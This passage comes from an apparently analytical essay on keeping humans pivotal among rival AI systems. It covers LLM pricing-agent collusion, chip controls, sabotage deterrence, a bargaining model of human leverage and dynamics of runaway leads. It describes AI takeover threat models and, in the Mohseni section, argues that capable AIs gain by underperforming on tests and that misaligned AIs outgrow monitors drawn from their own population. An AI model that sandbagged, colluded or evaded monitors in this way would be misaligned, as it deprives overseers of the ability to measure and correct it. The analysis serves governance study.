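| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

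Much of this supports Drexler. Different aims, unequal information and larger numbers of sellers all weakened collusion, although going from two sellers to three did not. The agents also failed to settle with a seller that ran on a different kind of algorithm, apparently because it couldn't interpret their attempts to cooperate. But unequal model size barely mattered. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle than equals did. This suggests a risk in staggering the capabilities of AI systems, because the differences might give them natural roles in a joint plan.

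*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that language models can keep prices high even in markets where standard learning algorithms usually end up competing. When sellers used different setups, high prices became more stable in some combinations and less stable in others. Humans therefore could not rely on variety alone and would have to test the specific combination they had.

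Humans may be able to break up a settlement between rival AI systems if they can change its payoffs. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on agents that used DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents expect to pay damages brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below it. The two more effective remedies both required someone with the power to impose a penalty or let a new seller into the market. Humans would need similar power over AI systems that had begun to settle with each other.

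### What these games can show about stronger systems

Experiments like these can refute sweeping claims. The Diplomacy results show that AI systems don't automatically side with each other, and the pricing results show that they can settle without exchanging messages. The percentages are much less useful, because a different prompt or set of opponents can change them severalfold. The models were also trained on text about cartels and board games, so they may partly have been imitating behavior described there.

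The games leave out the situation that matters most, in which two strong AI systems could seize something valuable from humans who are still able to help one of them. A model that raises a simulated price cannot disable its competitor, and a model that breaks a promise in Diplomacy loses only a game. Whether AI systems would favour each other over humans may also vary. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Behaviour differed between models but was predictable given the size of the stake and whether each player was a human or an AI.

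Extrapolating to stronger systems is harder still, because greater ability could make a settlement either easier or harder to reach. A stronger system might be better at proving that it will keep a promise, but also at hiding its strength or preparing a surprise attack. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke promises. Keppo and colleagues found that their main results also held for GPT-5-mini, a more capable model than the one they had mainly tested. Neither result covers systems that could inspect each other's goals or build a common successor. If AI systems gained those abilities, two rivals that had broken their promises in every earlier test might suddenly be able to keep them.

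## What humans must measure and control to correct the balance

Even if rival AI systems never reached a settlement with each other, one could still outgrow the rest. To prevent that, humans would have to run a control loop, in which they measure each system's strength, decide which to help or hold back, act, and measure again to see whether it worked. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, but AI systems could gain strength quickly and hide it.

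### A window of 40 days

In the earlier case where A and B each have a strength of 900 and humans have 10, humans stay pivotal only while the leader is less than about 1.1 per cent ahead. Suppose A grows 10 percentage points a year faster than B. Its lead reaches 1.1 per cent after

1.1 / 10 = 0.11 years

or about 40 days. Everything humans do has to fit into that time. If they need two weeks to test the systems, three to agree on a response and two to move their support, the support reaches B after 49 days. A then leads by about 1.3 per cent and can already beat B and humans together.

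Measurement errors make this harder. Suppose humans estimate each system's strength with a typical error of 1 per cent, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If A really leads by 1.1 per cent, B will still appear to be ahead about 22 per cent of the time, and humans will mistakenly help A. With a typical error of 5 per cent, this happens about 44 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Humans could average repeated measurements, but reducing the error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent takes 25 independent measurements, or nearly six months at one a week.

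Old information also leads to overcorrection. If humans react at once but their reports are a month old, A already leads by about 0.8 per cent when a report first shows it edging ahead. Suppose humans then give B enough computing power to gain 1.5 percentage points a month on A. B draws level in about 17 days, but humans learn this a month later, when B leads by 1.5 per cent and can beat everyone else. The overshoot equals the speed of the correction multiplied by the delay. If B had gained only 0.5 points a month, it would have ended up 0.5 per cent ahead and humans would still have been pivotal. Humans with old information therefore have to correct slowly, and a slow correction fails if A suddenly speeds up.

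### What to measure

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI system's strength to track, because chips and data centres are physical objects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to create a model and its performance on standard tests. But that correlation is across models of very different sizes, so it is little help in telling which of two nearly equal leading systems is 1 per cent ahead.

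Better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much as chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. American analysts who saw China stockpiling chips might conclude that it was racing ahead, even if it was only preparing a nationwide cloud service.

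Humans would therefore also have to test the AI systems themselves, which gives the systems an opportunity to hide what they can do.

### Moving computing power

Chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that license chip exports decide who gets computing power. They can reassign capacity in an existing data centre quickly, but a new data centre can take years to build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want sellers of advanced chips to apply for licences that name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should, and the chips could estimate their own location by timing signals from known landmarks. They propose this to keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, but a balancer could use the same records to steer new chips towards the weaker side.

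Taking computing power away from an unwilling owner would be much slower. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so officials might have many small sites to find.

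Colgan and colleagues concede that officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. But a balancer has to act well before such an emergency, perhaps against a law-abiding company that is slightly ahead of its rivals.

A broader criticism of limits on computing power is that better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, but think such limits might still weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A cap on each side's total data centre capacity would need no new technology beyond good tracking of the chip supply chain.

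### Restraining the leader or helping the laggard

Governments could also agree to limit whoever is ahead. Negotiating this might take years, so the agreement would have to be in place before anyone gained a large lead. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

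The two governments would still have to check on each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley expects a similar problem with AI, because whatever reassures one side about a training run may also reveal the other side's secrets.

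A leader that expects to win outright also has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley answers that a leader may still value warning of its rival's projects if it doesn't expect a small lead to last. A monitoring agreement is therefore easiest to reach while the contest looks undecided.

Sharing the leading model with the laggard could work much faster, since copying a model takes far less time than training one. The leading developer and its government control this option. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could make sharing a rule or a firm expectation, perhaps at a reasonable market price. A rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party to hold the model, and the leader would give up a valuable advantage. Special hardware could at least let the laggard run the model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

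Sharing an AI system can balance two countries without necessarily balancing their AI systems. If system A is misaligned and its developer shares it with the owners of system B, A now runs in both countries' data centres and the countries' AI systems are no longer rivals.

### Rules built into chips

Agreements to restrain or share need a way to verify compliance. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building this verification into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which all data and instructions would pass through on their way in or out. The processor could certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip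 permanently.

The second processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to run a large training job without a licence. Depending on the design, either the chip's owner could change the rules or a group of states would have to approve each change. Aarne and Petrie describe one arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding licences. This veto is meant to help lagging states bargain for a slowdown or for access to the leader's technology. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it regularly.

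Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Three months is more than twice the 40-day window, so a new rule could arrive too late. A balancer could shorten the interval to a week, but a dispute over one update might then shut down everyone's chips within days.

The main criticism is that this system doesn't exist yet and could take several years to develop. Petrie and colleagues reply that commercial chips already have some of the necessary security features, so early versions could build on those. Inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work could fill some of the gaps. At the factory, for example, testers might take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one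 of them.

A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing chips without the extra processor. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that states would stay in if three conditions held: other states could detect a defector soon enough to keep its chance of winning at 75 per cent or less, uncontrolled development carried at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and winning was no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance. As a rough check, if staying is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, leaving at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If a state thought winning was three times as good as the balance, leaving would be worth about 2.

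The designers want the devices to withstand attacks by hostile governments. An AI system that could find flaws no human had noticed might be harder to defend against.

### Sabotaging a project that pulls ahead

Intelligence agencies and armed forces have a more violent option, which is to sabotage a rival state's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to do this. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as they do in nuclear deterrence.

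A state would start with spying. It could then move to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missile strikes and finally wider hostilities. Defence is difficult because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground might take three to five times as long.

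Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists but must be maintained. They want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

Critics object that nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. MAIM's suggested line is fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state could approach this line gradually, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably even after its training ends. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said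 exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid. This is some evidence for their view, although the country's rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. One critic, David Abecassis, fears it could happen within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to see, but a line there would also delay some of AI's benefits.

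MIRI also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers watch training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace. Sabotage that only causes delay is a serious problem for deterrence but less of one for a balancer, who only has to slow the leader enough for the other side to keep up.

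Researchers at the RAND Corporation doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carries on anyway must spend heavily on defence and reveals its intentions. But the prospect of winning everything could also make both sides hurry. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that each side would then have reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such dangers as a product of the race to superintelligence itself, and think MAIM would reduce them.

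The threat could also become more dangerous as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles could deter them. MAIM restrains states, so it doesn't keep AI systems within the same country opposed to each other.

### How much leverage humans need

All of these methods assume that humans have something an AI system needs, or can do something it fears. Mohseni published a model in November 2026 that works out how much of this leverage is enough. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, all of which belonged to humans before AI. Because AI makes resources more productive, humans can live as well as before on a smaller share. If resources become *s* times as productive, the share they need is

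x = 1/s

If AI makes resources four times as productive, for example, humans need a share of 0.25.

An AI that cares nothing for humans will give them a share only if it gains by doing so. Suppose it could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without human help, so that its dependence on humans is 1 − *θ*. Suppose also that humans could cost it a fraction *γ* of its full output if bargaining failed. If the AI gives humans a share *x*, it keeps 1 − *x* at full productivity. If bargaining fails, it is left with *θ* − *γ*. It will therefore agree only to shares smaller than (1 − *θ*) + *γ*, and humans can be better off than before only if

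1/s < (1 − θ) + γ

The AI's dependence on humans plus the losses they can impose must exceed the share humans need. That share must also be large enough to sustain the human work and institutions the AI relies on.

Suppose humans need leverage of at least 0.25 to get a deal that leaves them as well off as before. If the AI would lose 20 per cent of its output without them, and they could do damage equal to another 10 per cent, their leverage is 0.30 and such a deal is possible. If robots then take over more human work and the AI's dependence falls to 10 per cent, leverage falls to 0.20 and the AI will reject any such deal. The damage humans can do may also shrink relative to the AI's output. If output grows tenfold and humans can do only the same damage, that damage falls from 10 per cent of output to 1 per cent.

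Humans and an AI may also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. An AI with enough bargaining power will give humans only what keeps them useful, or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is more. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. A deal good for both sides existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but an AI with no concern for humans agreed to one in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

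Once an AI needs nothing from humans and has nothing to fear from them, their welfare depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni measures this on a scale from 0, for no concern about humans, to 1, for perfect alignment. If humans need a 0.25 share of the resources, the AI must score at least about 0.28 if it can produce 1 unit of what it wants from all the resources, and about 0.98 if it can produce 100. These numbers depend on the units, but the required score approaches 1 as the AI becomes more productive, as long as it always values more resources. If the AI cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, it needs a higher score to treat people just as well. If humans value being able to correct the AI, it must also care enough to accept correction.

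### When competition for human help stops working

Mohseni agrees that bidding among rival AIs raises humans' share, but only up to 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is what an AI can produce without human help, as a fraction of what it can produce with it. An AI that wins human help by offering a share *x* keeps 1 − *x*. An AI that loses the bidding still produces *θ*, so no AI will offer more than 1 − *θ*. If AIs can do 80 per cent as well without humans, even fierce bidding gives humans at most 0.20, which is less than the 0.25 they need. If AIs can do everything alone, the highest bid is zero, however many bidders there are.

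This result assumes that an AI that loses the bidding can carry on peacefully by itself. In an undecided contest, the loser might lose everything to the winner, and human help could then be worth far more than the output it adds. A and B might each offer a great deal for the last 1 per cent of strength needed to win. Mohseni's limit therefore doesn't rule out a period in which humans contribute little but still decide the outcome. But the winner would have to keep its promise after winning. Humans would also have to add something to one side's strength, because otherwise they couldn't change the outcome of even the closest contest.

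Humans also weaken their position if they compete with each other. Suppose AIs need electricity and several identical groups of people can supply it. Each group will underbid the others until it gets no more than it would have without a deal, however badly the AIs need the electricity. Leverage therefore requires a chokepoint, something the AIs need and can get only from one supplier or from a coalition that acts together.

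Whoever controls the chokepoint gets the benefit. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the chips that AIs rely on. This group stays better off than before AI, even with no alignment, until the AIs can do 92 per cent as well without it. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off once the AIs can do half as well without the group. The gap arises because the example assumes that most people have less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. If a few companies or governments control the chips, humans collectively may be pivotal while most people have no say.

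### Why capable systems would hide and misaligned ones would spread

If humans halt any AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to do badly on tests. If continuing is worth 10 to it and testers catch 60 per cent of cheats, its expected gain from hiding its abilities is 4, so it should hide them whenever the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than that. The same is true of aligned and misaligned AIs, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to let apparently weak ones continue.

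If humans balance AI systems by taking computing power from whichever looks strongest and giving it to whichever looks weakest, every rival gains by looking weak. Mohseni recommends that humans track how much of what AIs need still depends on people, and that they never use capability alone to decide whether to halt a system.

Misaligned AIs may also spread among aligned ones, because an aligned AI gives some of its resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps everything and can use it to grow. Suppose aligned AIs give away a quarter of their resources, and monitors take half the resources of each misaligned AI they catch. If monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned AIs, the average loss is 20 per cent, which is less than aligned AIs give away, so misaligned AIs multiply. If monitors catch 60 per cent, the average loss is 30 per cent and misaligned AIs die out.

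The danger is greater if the monitors come from the same population of AIs that they watch. Suppose they would catch 80 per cent of misalignment if all of them were aligned, and less as more of them became misaligned. Misalignment then dies out if fewer than 37.5 per cent of the AIs are misaligned, and takes over completely above that level. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside that population.

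One very well-aligned AI would not solve the problem. If several AIs care about humans to some degree, each would prefer that another use its resources to support human welfare. The more generous AIs give more away and grow more slowly, so the less generous ones gradually gain control of the resources.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs humans less and bargains harder, and that conflict between them harms AI less and humans more. The model doesn't imply any of these changes. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might continue to depend on humans. The argument that misaligned AIs spread also requires AIs that keep more resources to grow faster.

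The standard is also demanding, because humans fail it as soon as they are worse off than before AI. If they need a share of 0.25 to meet it, a share of 0.15 would still give them about 71 per cent of their former welfare. Humans who only wanted to survive could manage with less leverage.

Cells and mitochondria, the structures that supply their energy, have stayed together despite being very unequal partners. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker or controls its reproduction. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

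Others expect economic growth to make supporting humans so cheap that AI would hardly notice the expense. Mohseni accepts that growth lowers the cost, but an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to pay even a small amount. Such an AI might leave humans alone if it wanted nothing they had, but one with insatiable goals would want their land and energy, and could outbid them without starting a war.

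Humans might also use their remaining leverage to stop AI development before it makes them unnecessary. Both sides could lose if AI would have brought large benefits, so an AI might gain by committing itself to fair terms in advance. Partial alignment doesn't necessarily make stopping less likely. In Mohseni's example, humans stopped development wastefully in 65 per cent of cases when the AI had no alignment and in 86 per cent when its alignment was 0.8. The rate rose because the better deal they already had gave them more to lose. Wasteful stopping never occurred when alignment was 0.998 or higher. Mohseni argues that any device to hold AI to its promises should be built while humans can still halt development, because later they would negotiate for it from a weaker position.

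Laws could provide such a device, for example by giving AIs property rights that they would lose if they violated humans' property rights. Mohseni doubts that this would be enough once AIs gained nothing from trading with people. The law would then need an enforcer stronger than the AIs, and if that enforcer were an AI, humans' protection would depend on whether it cared about them.

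## Forces that push a standoff towards one winner

An enforcer stronger than every AI would already be a singleton. Rival AI systems could also produce one without anyone intending it, because a lead can help the leader gain a larger one and bad luck can ruin a rival that has done nothing wrong.

### When a small lead grows

Suppose A starts with a strength of 1.1 and B with 1.0, and both follow the same law of growth:

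speed of growth = sizeᵖ

The number *p* measures how much a party's size helps it grow. A party twice as large as another adds twice as much if *p* is 1 and four times as much if *p* is 2.

| Speed of growth | Time | A | B | A ÷ B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of size (*p* = ½) | 10 | 36.6 | 36 | 1.02 | 0.6 |
| Size (*p* = 1) | 2.3 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Size squared (*p* = 2) | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 100 |

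When *p* is 1, A stays 10 per cent ahead for ever. The proportional lead shrinks if *p* is below 1 and widens if *p* is above 1. When *p* is 2, a party's size is its starting size divided by (1 − starting size × time), so A, which starts at 1.1, reaches 1.1/0.01, or 110, at time 0.9. Shortly afterwards the formula would make A infinite, so it can describe only part of the process.

Humans can decide the contest only while A − B is smaller than their own strength, so the last column matters more to them than the ratio. Even in the first row, where the ratio gets close to one, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6. If human strength stayed fixed, humans could lose the deciding weight even as the ratio became more even every year.

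In all three cases, however, B reaches each size between 0.09 and 0.10 units of time after A did. The same delay gives A a larger advantage in strength when growth is faster. If strength doubles every year, a lead of three months makes A about 19 per cent stronger than B. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes A eight times as strong.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI developers already use AI to do AI research, so a leader's better model can help it build the next one. Economists describe the strength of this loop with a number called the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines it as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. For example, returns are 2 if doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient.

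Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that runs twice as efficiently then supplies twice as much research effort, which goes into the next improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, growth then heads towards infinity only if returns exceed 1. This is the same threshold as in the table. In the standard model, *p* is 1 + *λ* − *β* and returns are *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Both exceed 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*.

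Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who warn that they are very uncertain. A shortage of computing power may well get in the way too, because researchers need it for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection that extra thinking may be of little use without extra chips to test the ideas on. In one simple version, Ho and Whitfill give computing power two thirds of the weight in research. Holding the supply of chips fixed then divides every estimate by three, which turns 1.2 and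 1.9 into 0.4 and about 0.6, so the loop would fizzle out instead of exploding.

Nobody has measured well how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that earlier studies may have erred in both directions. Some underestimated how fast software was improving, which makes an explosion look less likely than it is. They also overlooked improvements that help mainly in very large training runs, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is, because those improvements need more chips.

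Another approach is to ask how much more productive researchers become when they get a better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. While Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, its engineers came to report a fourfold productivity gain from using them, or about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

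Crossing the threshold would not make a small lead decisive at once. Returns of 1.5 are compatible with a *p* of only 1.2, for instance if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. A would then be 16 per cent ahead of B once B had grown tenfold, and 48 per cent ahead once B had grown a thousandfold. That is far smaller than the elevenfold lead in the table, but it could easily be enough to end humans' role as the pivotal party.

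*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dramatic view, whose supporters expect that once AI automates AI research, progress will compound exponentially and any lead can only grow. However, exponential growth widens the ratio between the leader and its rivals only if the leader grows at a higher rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that improvement comes in rounds, since each AI system has to exist before it can help build a better one. A finite number of rounds cannot produce infinite growth, however much each one adds. Suppose A and B start at 1.1 and 1.0, and each adds the square of its current size every round. After four rounds, A has about 4,440 and B has 1,806, so A is about two and a half times as strong. The lead still widens, but much more slowly than it would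 if growth were continuous.

Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, settle at a fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. If B followed the same path a few months behind A, A's proportional lead would widen in the first phase, stay the same in the second and shrink in the third. B might then catch up, unless A had already used its lead to disable B.

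### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might win by outgrowing its rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies the *p* = 2 curve to national economies. If AI and robots let a country turn its output directly into more labour, larger economies may grow at a faster rate than smaller ones. The largest could then come to produce over 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

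Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, would fall behind a bloc made up of the other 75 per cent. To outgrow everyone, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output, the same share that lets a state beat all the others combined in Wagner's model. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

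Davidson also considers whether the members of a winning bloc would hold back for fear of being next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. This kind of fear protected the weakest party in the models of ruling groups. He doubts it would give much protection here, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government can stop its own country from splitting.

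The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that rivals can often buy, steal or imitate what a leader has to discover. OpenAI made similar systems easier to build just by announcing its reasoning model o1. Customers can train their own models on a leader's outputs. And if American companies compete to sell AI services to German factories, the factories that build the next generation of machines will be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

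Copying limits a lead but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose A's own research makes it grow 10 percentage points a year faster than B, but B copies half of A's lead each year. A's lead stops growing at 20 per cent, because copying half of that adds 10 per cent a year to B's strength. If secrecy cuts the share copied each year to one twentieth, A's lead stops growing only at 200 per cent, when A is three times as strong as B.

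Secrets might become much easier to keep once AI systems do the research. A reader argued in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that leaks and spying depend on people who know the secrets, and a company run by AIs might have no such people. The reader also expected a leader to become harder to hack as it pulled ahead. Better secrecy seems plausible for research methods that stay inside the company, but less so for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

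A company would need to grow even faster than a country. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires factories and machines worth $1 trillion, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's assets double every month, they reach $512 trillion after nine months. If they double once a year, they reach about $1.7 trillion in that time, and rivals catch up. Davidson expected something close to yearly doubling soon after AI matches humans, but he later came to think the faster case more plausible if AI first improves itself a great deal.

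Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output for a few years might claim 90 per cent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and its rivals could not get them later by copying its technology.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a broader reason to expect shares to stay constant. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), he suggests that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain long-run influence, humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. If everyone can match everyone else's best strategy, all parties grow in proportion, as they do when *p* is 1. Humans who started with 2 against 5 and 4 would then remain pivotal, because their strength would grow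 in proportion to the gap between the other two.

The assumption fails wherever size itself raises the growth rate, because a small party can copy a large one's plan but not its size. Humans would also need AI that reliably serves them to copy what the other AIs do. Christiano recognised that the assumption could fail because such AI is hard to build, and that same difficulty led people to consider relying on rivalry among AIs.

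### Ruin by bad luck

Rivals can also lose their balance when neither has any advantage. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, and in every round a fair coin decides which of them takes one unit from the other. Sooner or later, one of them will have nothing. The average wait is the product of the two starting amounts:

50 × 50 = 2,500 rounds

If each round moves five units instead of one, the average falls to 100 rounds. At one round a month, that is a little over eight years instead of about 208.

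Adding rivals prolongs a standoff, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the same 100 units are split equally among four rivals, and each round is a fair bet of one unit between two of those still in the game. It takes 3,750 rounds on average for a single winner to emerge. With 100 rivals holding one unit each, it takes 4,950, just under double the 2,500 for two equal rivals.

In a fair game, each party's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share. If humans started with 10 units and two rivals had 45 each, humans would win everything one time in ten and lose everything the other nine.

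A slight bias makes an enormous difference. Return to two rivals with 50 units each, betting one unit a round:

| Who is favoured when the two are unequal | Average rounds until one is ruined |
|---|---|
| The leader wins 55% of rounds | about 450 |
| Neither | 2,500 |
| The trailing side wins 55% of rounds | about 1.1 million |

Real contests have no fixed stakes, and AI systems could keep growing during them, so these numbers are not forecasts. But a balancer who could reliably tilt the odds by five percentage points towards the weaker side would delay one side's ruin far longer than one who only kept the contest fair. Tilting the odds towards the stronger side by mistake would do corresponding harm. Even the helpful tilt only postpones ruin, because a long enough run of bad luck will eventually overcome it.

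### Recovering from a weak position

Ecologists face a similar question when species compete for the same food. Two species can live side by side for years while one slowly dies out, so seeing both today is poor evidence that both will last. Ecologists usually test whether each species would recover if it became rare while its competitor was common.

In the simplest model, the growth rate of a rare species is proportional to 1 − *α*, where *α* is the harm it suffers from each member of the common species, relative to the harm its own members do to each other. If *α* is 0.8, the rare species grows at 20 per cent of its maximum rate and recovers. If *α* is 1.2, it shrinks and disappears. Lasting coexistence therefore requires each species to limit its own growth more than the other's, for example because the two prefer slightly different food.

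AI developers might pass this test if a small developer could survive on a speciality that the leader neglects, or could copy the leader cheaply. They might fail it if a competitive model had a minimum cost, because a developer with a hundredth of the leader's income cannot get a usable product from a hundredth of a training run. An AI system that had lost its chips would be even worse off. Unlike a plant, which can return from a few seeds, it could return only if somebody were willing to run a saved copy.

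Humans must also be able to recover after falling behind, and this has to be tested separately from whether the AI systems can. Two AI systems could each recover whenever the other pulled ahead, for centuries, while the human share of influence shrank to nothing.

Alliances can also help competitors who have fallen behind recover. In multiplayer empire-building games, larger empires grow faster, yet the player who takes an early lead often fails to win. The others see the threat and unite against the leader, who can beat any one of them but not all of them together. AI systems would have the same reason to unite, and if they did so dependably, a small lead might never become decisive.

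How well this works depends on how quickly the others act. Suppose three rivals start at 1.0 against A's 1.1, and all four grow separately with *p* at 2. At time 0.5, A is only 22 per cent ahead of each rival, and the three together could easily defeat it. By time 0.86, A is as strong as all three combined. Rivals that waited for unmistakable evidence of a runaway leader could therefore act too late. If they acted early but then agreed to merge, the alliance itself would become the single winner.

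### Attacking before the others can defend themselves

A leader that expected such an alliance might strike before it formed. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this possibility to three lengths of time. The first AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The second starts later, by a lag, and then needs time to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

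attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 60 days, the leader wins easily. If the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready after 18 days and both AIs survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty in each figure, a single winner is almost certain in the first case, but the chance of one is about 0.3 per cent in the second.

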